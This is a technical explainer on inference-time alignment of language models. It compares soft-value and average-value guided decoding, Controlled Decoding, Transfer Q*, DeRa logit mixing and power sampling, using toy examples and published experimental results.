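Zhao and colleagues weight each partial response by the same ratio in exponentiated form, exp(−ρ), which is the local normalizer divided by the prefix score. This weight determines which partial responses their sampler copies and which it drops. They also describe a training loss, related to soft Q-learning, that in this notation is the squared residual plus the squared error on complete responses. The loss needs no completions for intermediate prefixes because ρ depends only on scores at the prefix and one token later.

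### What token-level sampling saves

Rejection sampling of whole responses is also exact, but the number of samples it needs grows with the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y), which Rohatgi and colleagues call the sequence-level coverage coefficient. With the soft value, a decoder can apply the same method to each token, and the number of samples needed per token then grows with the largest ratio of next-token probabilities, the action-level coverage coefficient.

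For a response of H steps, the sequence-level coefficient can be as large as 2ᴴ even when the action-level coefficient is only 2. For example, suppose a base model writes 30 tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a rule accepts only one of the possible strings. Sampling whole responses until one is accepted takes about a billion attempts on average, while rejecting token by token takes an average of two attempts per step, or 60 in all.

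The gap is also large when the reward is gentler. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the base model again writes random bits, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β = 1/H. The optimal policy writes a one with probability 0.731 at each position. At 128 tokens, its KL divergence from the base model is only 14 nats, but rejecting whole responses would take about 10²¹ attempts. Rejecting individual tokens instead takes about 187 attempts in total.

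Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm sees only the rewards of complete responses, the number of reward evaluations it needs must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the sequence-level coefficient C. In their proof, they give a reward of 1 to a random fraction 10/C of all strings and set λ = log C, so that the optimal policy puts at least 90% of its probability on those strings. If C is a million, one string in 100,000 has a reward, and an algorithm that checks 25,000 strings has at least a 75% chance of finding none. In that case, it can't distinguish this problem from one with no reward at all.

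The figure of about two draws per step depends on a well-chosen acceptance threshold. Madhow and colleagues analyse a sampler that uses one upper bound on the reward for every prefix. If rewards lie between −B and B, the only general limit on its expected number of draws per step is exp(2λB). With B = 1, that is about 7 draws at λ = 1 and 22,000 at λ = 5, and they call strong guidance with a single bound computationally infeasible. They instead learn a separate threshold for each state. On a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over many passes, this method matched best-of-N sampling with 20–40% fewer queries to the model.

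An ordinary language model outputs the probabilities of all next tokens at once, so a decoder can compute the local normalizer directly, without rejection sampling. But it must then evaluate the soft value of every token in the vocabulary. In one test, Rohatgi and colleagues generated 32 tokens per response from a vocabulary of about 150,000, so evaluating every token would have taken about 4.8 million evaluations per response. They instead drew 32 candidates from the base model at each step and picked one in proportion to its value. This approximation approaches the exact rule as the number of candidates grows.

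### Why the soft value is hard to compute

These savings require the decoder to already have the soft value, which Rohatgi and colleagues describe as typically intractable to compute. The soft value is defined as an average over every completion of a prefix, and early in a response that average is as impractical to compute as Z. The recursion doesn't reduce the work, because it has to visit every intermediate prefix.

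The soft value is sometimes easy to compute. In the example with random bits, each remaining token adds the same amount to it, so a decoder only needs to count the ones so far and the tokens left. This shortcut isn't available when the reward model reads a whole essay.

An alternative is to average exp(λr) over sampled completions, but rare completions can dominate the average. Suppose one completion in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. At λ = 10, the expected exp(λr) is about 23, and the rare completion contributes 96% of it. A sample of 100 completions misses it about 90% of the time. The estimate is then 1, and the decoder gives the token 1/23 of the correct weight. At λ = 1, missing it changes the weight by only 0.2%.

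Most practical methods therefore train a model to predict exp(λr), or something close to it, from the prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues' version samples responses from the base model and minimizes the squared error between the prediction at each prefix and the final outcome. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictions converge to the correct values. Madhow and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of sampled responses that grows exponentially with the weight λ.

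Some soft values are hard to learn even when the reward is simple. Rohatgi and colleagues built a base model that writes random bits, except that every fourth or fifth bit records whether the number of ones since the last such bit is odd or even. The reward requires every check bit to be 0. Scoring a prefix that ends in a check bit is easy. One token earlier, the scorer must compute the parity of the preceding bits, which is notoriously difficult to learn by gradient descent. Training was much slower at those positions.

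### Why a new weight needs a new soft value

Changing λ changes the soft value itself. In the toy model, the soft value of A rises from 1.434 at λ = 1 to 1.770 at λ = 3. It approaches the average reward, 1, as λ goes to zero and the highest reward, 2, as λ grows. So computing the scores at λ = 1 and then raising only the multiplier does not give the optimal policy for the new weight.

| Multiplier | Probability of A with scores from λ = 1 | Probability of A with recomputed scores |
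|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.704 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.910 |

The residual test detects the mismatch. At a multiplier of 2, the old score for A gives 2 × 1.434 − log 27.8 = −0.457, so the decoder writes A too rarely.

Zhou and colleagues avoid retraining by learning the whole distribution of final rewards for the base model's completions of each prefix. This distribution doesn't depend on λ, so a decoder can use it to compute the soft value for any weight. If the reward is 0 or 1, the distribution is given by the probability p that the base model succeeds, and the soft value is (1/λ) log(1 − p + p · exp(λ)). For other rewards, their network predicts a histogram. They used a 1-billion-parameter network to guide a 70-billion-parameter model.

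To collect training data, they follow the current steered policy up to a random point, let the base model finish the response and record the reward. The recorded rewards come from the distribution the formula requires, at prefixes the decoder is likely to reach. But those prefixes depend on the weight used in training, so the estimates may be less accurate at a much larger weight.

A learned distribution doesn't remove the difficulty with rare completions either. If the network estimates p as 0.002 when it is really 0.001, the error barely changes the token's weight at λ = 1 but nearly doubles it at λ = 10.

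## Using the average future reward in place of the soft value

The soft value is hard to estimate, so many decoders instead score a prefix yᵗ by its average value, M(yᵗ) = E₀[r | yᵗ], which is the expected reward when the base model completes the prefix. Unlike the soft value, M has no exponential inside the average and doesn't depend on the weight, so one trained scorer works at every λ.

The average value is also less sensitive to rare completions. In the earlier example, one completion in a thousand after a token has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The average value is 0.001, so an estimate from samples that miss the rare completion is off by only 0.001. But the rare completion then has almost no effect on decoding, even when the estimate is perfect. At λ = 10, the exact rule multiplies the token's base probability by 23 before renormalizing, while using the average value multiplies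 it by 1.01.

### The objective behind Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues call their method Controlled Decoding. At each prefix, it chooses the next-token distribution p that maximizes

λ · A(yᵗ; p) − KL(p ‖ π₀(· | yᵗ)), with A(yᵗ; p) = Σᵥ p(v) M(yᵗv) − M(yᵗ)

A is the advantage, the expected gain in average value from drawing the next token from p instead of from the base model. The base model's own advantage is zero, because M(yᵗ) is the mean of M(yᵗv) over the tokens it would write. Their Theorem 2.1 gives the unique maximizer:

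p(v) ∝ π₀(v | yᵗ) · exp(λM(yᵗv))

The proof is the same as for whole responses, applied to a single token.

The theorem holds for a decoder that steers one token and then lets the base model finish the response. Controlled Decoding steers every token, so the rest of the response will usually get more reward than M predicts. This is why the token-level objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective, and the theorem does not show that the decoder samples from the tilted distribution.

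There are two ways to train the scorer. The first, CD-FUDGE, adapts the 2021 method FUDGE. It samples responses from the base model and, at every prefix, minimizes the squared error between the score and the response's final reward. The mean minimizes squared error, so with enough samples the scores approach M. In the toy model, the prefix A would have targets of 0 and 2 equally often and end up with a score of 1. The convergence proof assumes a condition on the loss that rules out bad stopping points for gradient descent, and this condition is hard to verify for a neural network.

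The second method, CD-Q, uses the identity M(yᵗ) = Σᵥ π₀(v | yᵗ) M(yᵗv). It trains the score of each prefix towards the average of the scorer's own predictions one token later (a Bellman backup), and uses the actual reward only for complete responses. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities during training.

### The missing variance term

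Expanding the soft value in powers of λ shows what the average leaves out:

V(yᵗ) = M(yᵗ) + (λ/2) · Var₀[r | yᵗ] + (λ²/6) · (third central moment of r) + …

The variance measures how much the final reward differs across the base model's completions of the prefix. A wide range of outcomes helps a decoder that will keep steering, because it can raise the probability of the good ones later. The average future reward leaves out this benefit, which the soft value includes.

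In the toy model, the reward after A has mean 1 and variance 1, so the first two terms give 1 + λ/2. At λ = 0.1, this matches the exact soft value of 1.050. At λ = 1, it gives 1.5, while the exact value is 1.434. At λ = 3, it gives 2.5, which is higher than the reward of any response. The expansion is useful only when λ times the standard deviation of the future reward is small.

Only differences between the candidate tokens' values affect the next token's probabilities. To second order, the average-value rule gets the odds between two tokens wrong by a factor of exp((λ²/2) × the difference in the variance of future reward after each token). The error in the log-odds grows with λ², while the intended effect of guidance grows with λ.

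If the future reward has the same variance after every candidate, there is no error at this order, and some tasks have no error at all. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes random bits and the reward is the fraction of ones. The soft value and the average value of a prefix then differ by an amount that depends only on the prefix's length. All candidates at a step have the same length, so the average-value rule is exact for every λ in this example.

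The residual test from the exact rule gives the same result for whole responses. With M as the scorer, the residual at a prefix is

ρ(yᵗ) = λM(yᵗ) − log Σᵥ π₀(v | yᵗ) exp(λM(yᵗv))

The log of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so ρ is never positive. For small λ, it is about −(λ²/2) times the variance of M across next tokens. Each prefix where M varies a lot across next tokens therefore lowers the probability of every response that passes through it, relative to the optimum.

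### How the loss grows with the weight

In the toy model, A and B have the same average value of 1, so the average-value rule gives A a probability of 0.5 at every λ. At λ = 1, the residual at A is −0.434, which multiplies the optimal odds of 1.543 by exp(−0.434) = 0.648 and reduces them to even odds. The decoder can still favor the good ending after A, but it never raises the probability of A to make that ending more likely.

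| λ | Reward, average-value rule | KL | Best possible reward at that KL | Reward, exact rule at the same λ | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.381 | 0.164 | 1.399 | 1.462 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 1.482 | 0.302 | 1.535 | 1.762 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 1.498 | 0.338 | 1.564 | 1.905 | 1.005 |
| ∞ | 1.500 | 0.347 | 1.571 | 2.000 | 1.386 |

At λ = 1, the loss is small. For a user with β = 1, the rule's objective J is 1.217 against a maximum of 1.240, so the rule achieves 90% of the possible improvement over the base model. At λ = 3 and β = 1/3, it achieves 67%. Increasing the weight further can't help much, because the reward levels off at 1.5.

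The problem gets worse if B has a reward of 1.1 instead of 1, which makes its average value slightly higher than A's. As λ grows, the average-value rule first gains reward by choosing the good ending after A, but then it stops writing A. The expected reward peaks at about 1.49 near λ = 2, then falls to 1.34 at λ = 10 and 1.14 at λ = 30, while the KL divergence from the base model rises from 0.28 nats at λ = 2 to 0.54 nats at λ = 30. With the exact rule, a larger weight can never lower the expected reward. With the average-value rule, the expected reward can fall at high weights even when the reward model and the average values are exact.

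### Whose completions to average

The soft value can be written as an average of ordinary expected rewards, but the responses come from a range of policies:

V(yᵗ) = (1/λ) ∫₀^λ M_u(yᵗ) du

M_u(yᵗ) is the expected reward when the policy tilted with weight u completes the prefix. The formula follows from differentiating log E₀[exp(λr) | yᵗ] with respect to λ. At u = 0, the base model completes the prefix, so M₀ is the average value. The soft value lies between M₀ and M_λ, so completions from the base model underestimate it and completions from the fully steered policy overestimate it.

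| Completions after A come from | Score of A | Probability of A at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| All weights from 0 to 1 (soft value) | 1.434 | 0.607 |
| Policy tilted with λ = 1 | 1.762 | 0.682 |
| Best policy, with no KL penalty | 2.000 | 0.731 |

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) averages future reward over the base model's completions, as Controlled Decoding does, but makes a stronger claim. Its Proposition 3.1 presents the average-value rule as the solution to maximizing expected reward within a limit on the divergence of whole responses. The toy model is a counterexample, because at a divergence of 0.164 nats the rule earns an expected reward of 1.381 and another policy earns 1.399. The paper justifies learning values from the base model alone by assuming that the base model needs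 only a small change, which is the case where the rule is nearly optimal.

Their scorer is a separate network trained with TD(λ), whose λ is unrelated to guidance. TD(λ) mixes the final reward of a response with the scorer's own predictions at later tokens, so it lies between CD-FUDGE and CD-Q. At each step, they score only the k most likely tokens and give every other token the mean of those k scores. This keeps the whole vocabulary available while running the scorer on only k tokens.

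Experiments on summarization with a 7-billion-parameter base model compared this decoder with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model's parameters. The decoder earned more reward at each KL divergence for two of three qualities, faithfulness to the source and coverage of its main ideas. PPO earned more reward for conciseness, but GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated its summaries worse. In 60% of direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the decoder's summaries to PPO's. It preferred them to the best of 128 samples 49% of the time, and the decoder used at most a sixth as much compute as that sampling.

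Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, compared two kinds of scorer. The "explicit" one is a FUDGE scorer trained on a preference dataset, so its scores reflect the completions in that dataset and not those of the model they steered. The "implicit" one is the log-ratio of the probabilities that a tuned and an untuned small model give to the text so far. If the tuned model is exactly a tilted version of the untuned one, this log-ratio is λ times the soft value, up to a constant.

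The experiments used scorers based on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to steer versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In token-by-token sampling, the implicit scorer greatly increased the reward on a task of writing positive film reviews, while the explicit scorer had little effect. The explicit scorer was better for choosing between chunks of several tokens. The implicit scorer's advantage in token-by-token sampling fits the theory, since its log-ratio comes closer to the soft value, but the experiments don't isolate the cause, because the two scorers also differ in training and noise. The final method uses each scorer where it worked best.

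### Starting from an aligned model

In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that a decoder should use Q⋆, the expected reward when the best possible policy completes the response, and that Controlled Decoding's average reward over the base model's completions is a poor substitute. *Collab* (2025) likewise describes Controlled Decoding as an approximation to Q⋆, which is unavailable in practice.

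But the definition of Q⋆ has no KL penalty, so Q⋆ isn't the soft value either. In the toy model, Q⋆ gives A a score of 2 and, at λ = 1, a probability of 0.731, while the optimal probability is 0.607. With β = 1, the Q⋆ rule has a J of 1.206, slightly below the average-value rule's 1.217. The Q⋆ rule therefore wouldn't be optimal for whole responses even if a decoder could compute Q⋆.

Their decoder, Transfer Q⋆, replaces the unknown best policy with a model that someone has already trained for the same reward, and averages over that model's completions. It also takes its next-token probabilities from the aligned model, so the guidance adds to the effect of the earlier training:

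π(v | yᵗ) ∝ π_a(v | yᵗ) · exp(λ · M_a(yᵗv))

where π_a is the aligned model and M_a is the average reward of its completions. If π_a is the base model tilted with weight λ_a, the best policy at a total weight of λ_a + λ would use the soft value computed with π_a as the base model. Transfer Q⋆ uses the plain average under π_a in its place. The approximation is the same as in Controlled Decoding, but it starts from a model that already writes mostly good responses, so the variance it neglects is often smaller.

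Suppose the toy model is already tilted with a weight of 1, and the decoder adds a further weight of 1. The reward after A now has a variance of 0.42 instead of 1. The decoder writes A with probability 0.768 and gets an expected reward of 1.740 at a KL divergence of 0.614 nats from the original model. To three decimals, this is the best possible reward at that divergence. Starting from the original model, the average-value rule can never give an expected reward above 1.5.

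This advantage requires a model aligned to the target reward. If the available model was trained for a different reward, Chakraborty and colleagues weight each completion by how much more likely a model aligned to the target would be to write it than the available model. In theory this corrects the average, but a few completions can receive most of the weight. In practice, the algorithm draws only one completion for each of 10 candidate tokens, so each score is a noisy estimate of an average. A long response still requires many completions.

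Transfer Q⋆ improved on several methods in the paper's experiments. GPT-4 rated it at least as good as the paper's version of Controlled Decoding on 65–67% of 300 prompts in three evaluations, and at least as good as the aligned model alone on 70–77%. The paper approximated Controlled Decoding without a trained scorer because the original code was unavailable, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

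### Bounding the divergence

If rewards lie between 0 and r_max and a response has at most T tokens, Chakraborty and colleagues show that the divergence of their decoder from the original base model satisfies

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ (1/β_a + T/β) · r_max

Here β is the decoder's KL coefficient, 1/λ, and β_a is the aligned model's. The paper uses α for the decoder's coefficient and β for the aligned model's. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which adds minimum thresholds for secondary rewards, swaps the letters and gives the bound as (1/α + T/β₁) · Λ · r_max, where the extra factor Λ is for the weights on those rewards. T multiplies the decoder's term in both versions, so copying the formula without checking the letters can put T on the wrong term.

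For a decoder that steers the base model directly, the first term disappears and the bound is T · r_max/β. When scores lie between 0 and r_max, the local normalizer is at least 1, so each step multiplies a token's probability by at most exp(r_max/β). The log-ratio over T steps is therefore at most T · r_max/β.

The factor T is unnecessary if the scores are exact averages over the completions of the same model that the decoder steers. The log of each local normalizer is then at least λM at the current prefix, so the differences in M cancel along the response:

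log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ≤ Σₜ λ · [M(yᵗ) − M(yᵗ⁻¹)] = λ · (r(y) − M(y⁰))

Averaging over the decoder's responses gives KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ λ · (E_π[r] − E₀[r]), which is at most r_max/β whatever the response length. With r_max = 1, λ = 1 and 128 tokens, the bound falls from 128 nats to 1 nat. The same argument removes T from the bound for Transfer Q⋆ when its averages are exact.

With exact averages and λ = 1/β, the average-value rule increases the reward by at least β times the divergence, so the whole-response objective J is never lower than the base model's. The rule can still be far from optimal. A learned scorer doesn't satisfy the averaging identity exactly, so only the bound with T is certain to hold, provided the scores stay between 0 and r_max.

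### Controlled Decoding's experiments

Mudgal and colleagues ran their 2024 experiments on PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest version of a Google language model, and fine-tuned their scorers from the same model. Besides token-by-token sampling, they tested a blockwise version. It draws K continuations from the base model, each a block of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats until the response ends. This version has no guidance weight, because K and the block length set the strength of the guidance. If a block covers a whole response, the method becomes best-of-K sampling.

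The first experiment rewarded long replies to Reddit conversations, with r = log(length/1024), so the reward measured the target property exactly. Token-by-token guidance produced longer replies at a given KL divergence than the trained alternatives, including Direct Preference Optimization. Blockwise CD-Q did better still, and with K = 6 it roughly matched best-of-K with K = 50 in both length and divergence.

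The divergences for the blockwise and best-of-K methods are upper bounds. The true divergences may be smaller, in which case the plots understate how well these methods do. For best-of-K, the bound is log K − (K − 1)/K, or 2.93 nats at K = 50. In blockwise decoding, the same bound applies to each block. At K = 6 it is 0.96 nats per block, so the total for three blocks is nearly as large as the bound for best-of-50. All the comparisons use divergence over whole responses, which favours the trained methods because they optimize it directly.

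Token-by-token guidance was less successful in the second experiment, which used a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the responses. Blockwise guidance improved substantially on the trained methods and token-by-token guidance only a little, but neither matched best-of-K. On summarization, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO, a variant of preference optimization, but again fell short of best-of-K.

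One likely reason is the limited accuracy of the scorers. On held-out pairs of complete responses, the reward model agreed with human preferences 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and CD-FUDGE 62.9%. A scorer that is only moderately accurate on finished responses is unlikely to do better on unfinished ones. CD-FUDGE's length estimates were also much noisier than CD-Q's, which the researchers suspect is why CD-FUDGE did poorly in the blockwise version of the length task.

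Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same divergence. The blocks tested were at most 32 tokens long, because longer ones lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-K. Shorter blocks require more decisions based on unfinished text, where scorer errors and the missing variance term both matter. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

The scorers also worked on base models they had not been trained for. Moving a CD-Q scorer to a larger PaLM 2 model gave results on par with best-of-K for both length and helpfulness. This wasn't guaranteed, because the average value is defined by the base model's completions. Blockwise guidance at K = 8 on a model already trained with preference optimization gave about the same trade-off as guidance alone at K = 32, at a divergence of around 5 nats. About half of that divergence came from the preference optimization.

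### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some later work, such as *PITA* (2025), returns to the exponential average by defining the optimal value as the soft value. Other work keeps the token-by-token rule but changes how developers train the scorer or when the decoder uses it.

In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained scorers for small Qwen and Llama models and compared them with Transfer Q⋆. Each decoder steered every token, and a separate reward model rated 100 responses per test. Higher scores are better, and negative scores are normal for that reward model.

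| Scorer | Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B, helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B, harmlessness | Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Transfer Q⋆ | −4.52 | −2.94 | −18.38 | −18.72 |
| Every prefix predicts the final reward | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| Mean over prefixes predicts the final reward | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

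For both base models, Transfer Q⋆ produced less helpful responses than the base model alone, unlike in its original evaluation. The comparison is uneven because the trained scorers learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while Transfer Q⋆ used a smaller one. The reward model that rated the responses was also from the same family as the one used to train the scorers, which may favour those scorers.

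The third row uses the same loss as CD-FUDGE. Hu and colleagues criticize this loss for giving every prefix of a response the same target, which adds noise and can produce nearly identical scores for all tokens. But if the responses are sampled from the base model, the noise averages out and the scores approach the average future reward under the base model. Hu and colleagues trained on existing datasets, so their scores approach the average future reward when the writers of those datasets continue the response.

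The alternative in the last row only requires the mean score over a response's prefixes to equal the response's reward. It performed better, but it doesn't fix the scale of the scores. For responses of a fixed length T, a scorer that outputs M(y⁰) plus T times the latest change in M also has zero loss, but at the same λ it would steer T times as strongly as M. The weight that works best with such a scorer therefore can't be read as 1/β.

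Hu and colleagues also varied how many tokens the decoder steered. When it steered every token, raising the weight didn't consistently improve the responses and sometimes made them much worse. The best results usually came from steering 20–80% of tokens, chosen where the base model's next-token distribution had high entropy. The decoder could also use a larger weight at these settings. Steering random tokens worked less well, so the benefit came from the choice of positions.

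They attribute the damage from constant steering to noise in the scores and to conflict with the base model's distribution. The toy example with B at 1.1 suggests another possible cause, since steering with even exact average values can lower the reward as λ rises. The exact rule changes almost nothing where the base model is nearly certain, unless the soft values of the candidates differ greatly. Not steering at those steps should therefore do little harm, and it protects the text from scoring errors that a large λ would amplify.

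## Mixing the next-token scores of two models

Average-value decoders need a scorer trained to predict rewards from unfinished text. If there is already a copy of the base model aligned with a KL penalty, a decoder can get its scores by comparing the two models instead. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* introduced this method, called DeRa. With one model trained at KL coefficient β, a user can approximate models with other coefficients without training them.

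### One aligned model determines all the others

Suppose training reached the exact optimum at β, and call that model π_β. Rearranging the tilted formula gives

exp(r(y)/β) = Z · π_β(y) / π₀(y)

The optimum at a different penalty, β/m, is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(m · r(y)/β), and its exponential is the left side above raised to the power m. Substituting the right side gives a factor Zᵐ that is the same for every response and cancels when we normalize:

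π_{β/m}(y) ∝ π₀(y)¹⁻ᵐ · π_β(y)ᵐ

This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities renormalized over whole responses. Setting m = 0 gives the base model, m = 1 gives the aligned model, and m = 2 gives the optimum at half the KL penalty. The total guidance weight is λ = m/β. The formula no longer contains the reward, so the user doesn't need the reward model.

In the toy model, the tilted probabilities at λ = 1 are 0.072, 0.534 and 0.393. Squaring each one, dividing by its base probability and renormalizing gives 0.014, 0.776 and 0.210, which is the tilted distribution at λ = 2.

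The formula extends to several rewards. If a separate model was trained for each reward, the optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards is proportional to the product of the aligned models' probabilities, each raised to its weight mᵢ, and the base model's probability raised to 1 − Σmᵢ.

### The per-token version

Normalizing over whole responses is impractical, so DeRa mixes the next-token distributions instead:

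π̂(· | yᵗ) = softmax[ m · h_β + (1 − m) · h₀ ]

where h_β and h₀ are the logits of the aligned and base models after the prefix yᵗ. This is a guided step with weight m, and its score is the log-ratio of the two models' next-token probabilities. Running two models doubles the decoding time and memory. Averaging the models' parameters instead of their logits avoids this cost, but it performed worse in the DeRa experiments.

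For m between 0 and 1, each mixed logit lies between the logits of the two models. When m is above 1, the base model's weight 1 − m is negative, and the mixed logits go past the aligned model's in the direction training moved them. This extrapolation amplifies training errors along with the intended changes. At m = 10, a token whose probability training accidentally doubled gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times its base probability before renormalizing.

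### Where the approximation enters

Even with a perfectly trained aligned model, the per-token mixture differs from the whole-response mixture. The exact rule at weight m/β multiplies a token's base probability by the average of exp(m · r/β) over the base model's completions. DeRa instead averages exp(r/β) over those completions and then raises the average to the power m, which generally gives a different factor.

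In effect, DeRa reuses the soft value from weight 1/β with a new multiplier, which causes the mismatch seen in the toy model. With the aligned model at λ = 1 and m = 2, DeRa multiplies the base probability of A by 17.6 instead of 27.8. Both rules multiply the base probability of B by 7.4 because B's reward is certain.

| m | Probability of A, per-token mixture | Probability of A, exact optimum | Mixture's odds of A ÷ exact odds |
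|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.554 | 0.530 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.704 | 0.790 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.897 | 0.987 | 0.12 |

The mixture scores tokens with more variable future rewards too low when m is above 1 and too high when m is between 0 and 1. To second order in the weight, the error in the log-odds of two tokens is m(m − 1)/(2β²) times the difference in the variance of their future rewards. The size of this coefficient is at most 1/(8β²) between m = 0 and m = 1, but it grows roughly as m² above 1. The average-value rule has m² in place of m(m − 1), so its error is twice as large at m = 2.

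At a total weight of 2 in the toy model, DeRa reaches an objective J of 1.424 and the average-value rule reaches 1.331, out of a maximum of 1.434. DeRa achieves 98% of the possible improvement over the base model, and the average-value rule achieves 76%.

The difference comes entirely from the local normalizers. The per-token probabilities of a response multiply to the correct product, π₀(y)¹⁻ᵐ · π_β(y)ᵐ, divided by all of its local normalizers. The logarithm of each normalizer is m − 1 times the Rényi divergence (a relative of the KL divergence) between the two models' next-token distributions. For m > 1, DeRa therefore too rarely produces responses that pass through prefixes where the two models disagree strongly. At m = 2, the normalizer after A is 1.58, which lowers the odds of A against B from 3.76 to 2.38.

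The two mixtures agree at m = 0 and m = 1, and at any m if the product of the local normalizers is the same for every response. The example of random bits rewarded for the fraction of ones meets this condition, because every step has the same normalizer. The two mixtures also agree on the last token of a response, where there are no later tokens to average over.

As with the average-value rule, a large weight can lower the reward, even with a perfect aligned model. If B had a reward of 1.5 in the toy model, the aligned model at λ = 1 would write A slightly less often than B. Raising m makes the decoder favor B more and more. The expected reward peaks at 1.72 near m = 3, falls to 1.67 at m = 10 and approaches 1.5 as m grows, while the exact optimum's reward approaches 2.

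### Token temperature and whole-response power

Temperature sampling involves the same approximation. Suppose the reward is the base model's own log-probability, r(y) = log π₀(y). The tilted distribution is then proportional to π₀(y)^α with α = 1 + λ. Researchers call this the power distribution, and it favors whole responses that already have high probability under the base model. Sampling at temperature 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so separately for each next token, renormalizing each time.

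The exact next-token rule is

π_α(v | yᵗ) ∝ π₀(v | yᵗ)^α · ζ(yᵗv)

where ζ(yᵗv) is the sum, over all completions of the longer prefix, of their base probabilities raised to the power α. Low-temperature sampling leaves out ζ. In Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, the difference appears as a sum of powers against a power of sums: the power distribution raises each full response to the power α before adding, and temperature adds first.

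*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example. The base model's first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the next token is *a* with probability 0.9, and after *b*, the two tokens are equally likely. At α = 2, responses starting with *b* have probability 0.308 under low-temperature sampling but 0.213 under the power distribution, because neither ending after *b* is very likely.

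The gap can be much larger. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, constructs models in which low-temperature sampling almost never picks the first token that the power distribution favors. For example, suppose the base model starts with A a quarter of the time and always continues it the same way, and otherwise starts with C, followed by one of ten equally likely endings. At α = 4, A comes first in 1.2% of low-temperature samples and 92.5% of samples from the power distribution.

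Lowering the temperature of the whole-response distribution always reduces its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives an example where lowering the per-token temperature increases it. A simple case is a model that writes X 60% of the time, followed by any of 1,000 equally likely tokens, and otherwise writes Y with a fixed ending. Lowering the per-token temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes X nearly certain and raises the entropy of the responses from 4.8 to 6.9 nats.

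When a decoder combines a reward with a low temperature, the reward can reweight either the per-token tempered model or the power distribution. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines both versions. The two differ by the local normalizers, so they generally assign different probabilities to the same response.

It is less clear that the missing factor matters for accuracy. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models of at most 7 billion parameters to match the power distribution at α = 4. They sampled at temperature 1/4, so the models only had to learn the missing factor, (1/α) · log ζ. On mathematics and science questions, accuracy gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and appeared only when the base model was reasonably suited to the task.

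Karan and Du reported that a sampler aimed at the power distribution reached accuracy close to that of reinforcement learning. Talwar and colleagues attribute such gains to keeping high-probability responses, since the samplers they tested did not converge to the distribution at realistic budgets. Their results concern a reward that is only loosely related to correctness, so approximating the distribution better could still help when the reward measures quality more directly.

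### Comparison with retrained models

To test DeRa, its developers trained separate models at several KL coefficients and compared them with mixtures of the reference model and the model trained at β = 0.1. In the simplest test, T5-small, a text-to-text model, wrote summaries that earned a reward of 0 if their length was between 40 and 50 and −1 otherwise. The mixtures and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths as m varied. Both also produced worse summaries at larger m, according to a PaLM 2 judge.

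The second test used T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. The values of m ranged from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to KL coefficients β from 0.2 to 0.01. PaLM 2 Large compared summaries for 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixtures and retrained models generally agreed, even above m = 1, and by both measures β = 0.1 was too strong a penalty.

A more sensitive measure is how often a model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. On this measure, the mixtures and retrained models were close at small m but moved apart as m rose above 1. The researchers expected this, because the per-token mixture becomes a poor approximation when it extrapolates. Judging sampled summaries can hide such differences, since two models can assign different probabilities to a text and still write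 summaries of similar quality.

These comparisons test whether DeRa predicts the result of retraining, which is what a developer choosing β needs to know. They don't measure how close DeRa comes to the exact optimum, because neither the model used in the mixture nor the retrained models are exact optima. A mixture can match a retrained model when both miss the optimum in similar ways.

Choosing β this way can save a lot of training. Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, was originally tuned at β = 0.1. Its GPT-4 ratings on a conversation benchmark stayed near their peak at m = 0.5, so the researchers retrained it at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on that benchmark, against 7.37 for the original, but solved 30.0% of grade-school math problems, up from the original's 12.7%. The model had solved 36.5% before preference tuning.

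Very large values of m produced broken text. At m = 10, Zephyr ran words together while refusing to help make a fake credit card. In another experiment, a PaLM 2 model's task was to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding claims. It invented less at m = 2 than at small m, but at m = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

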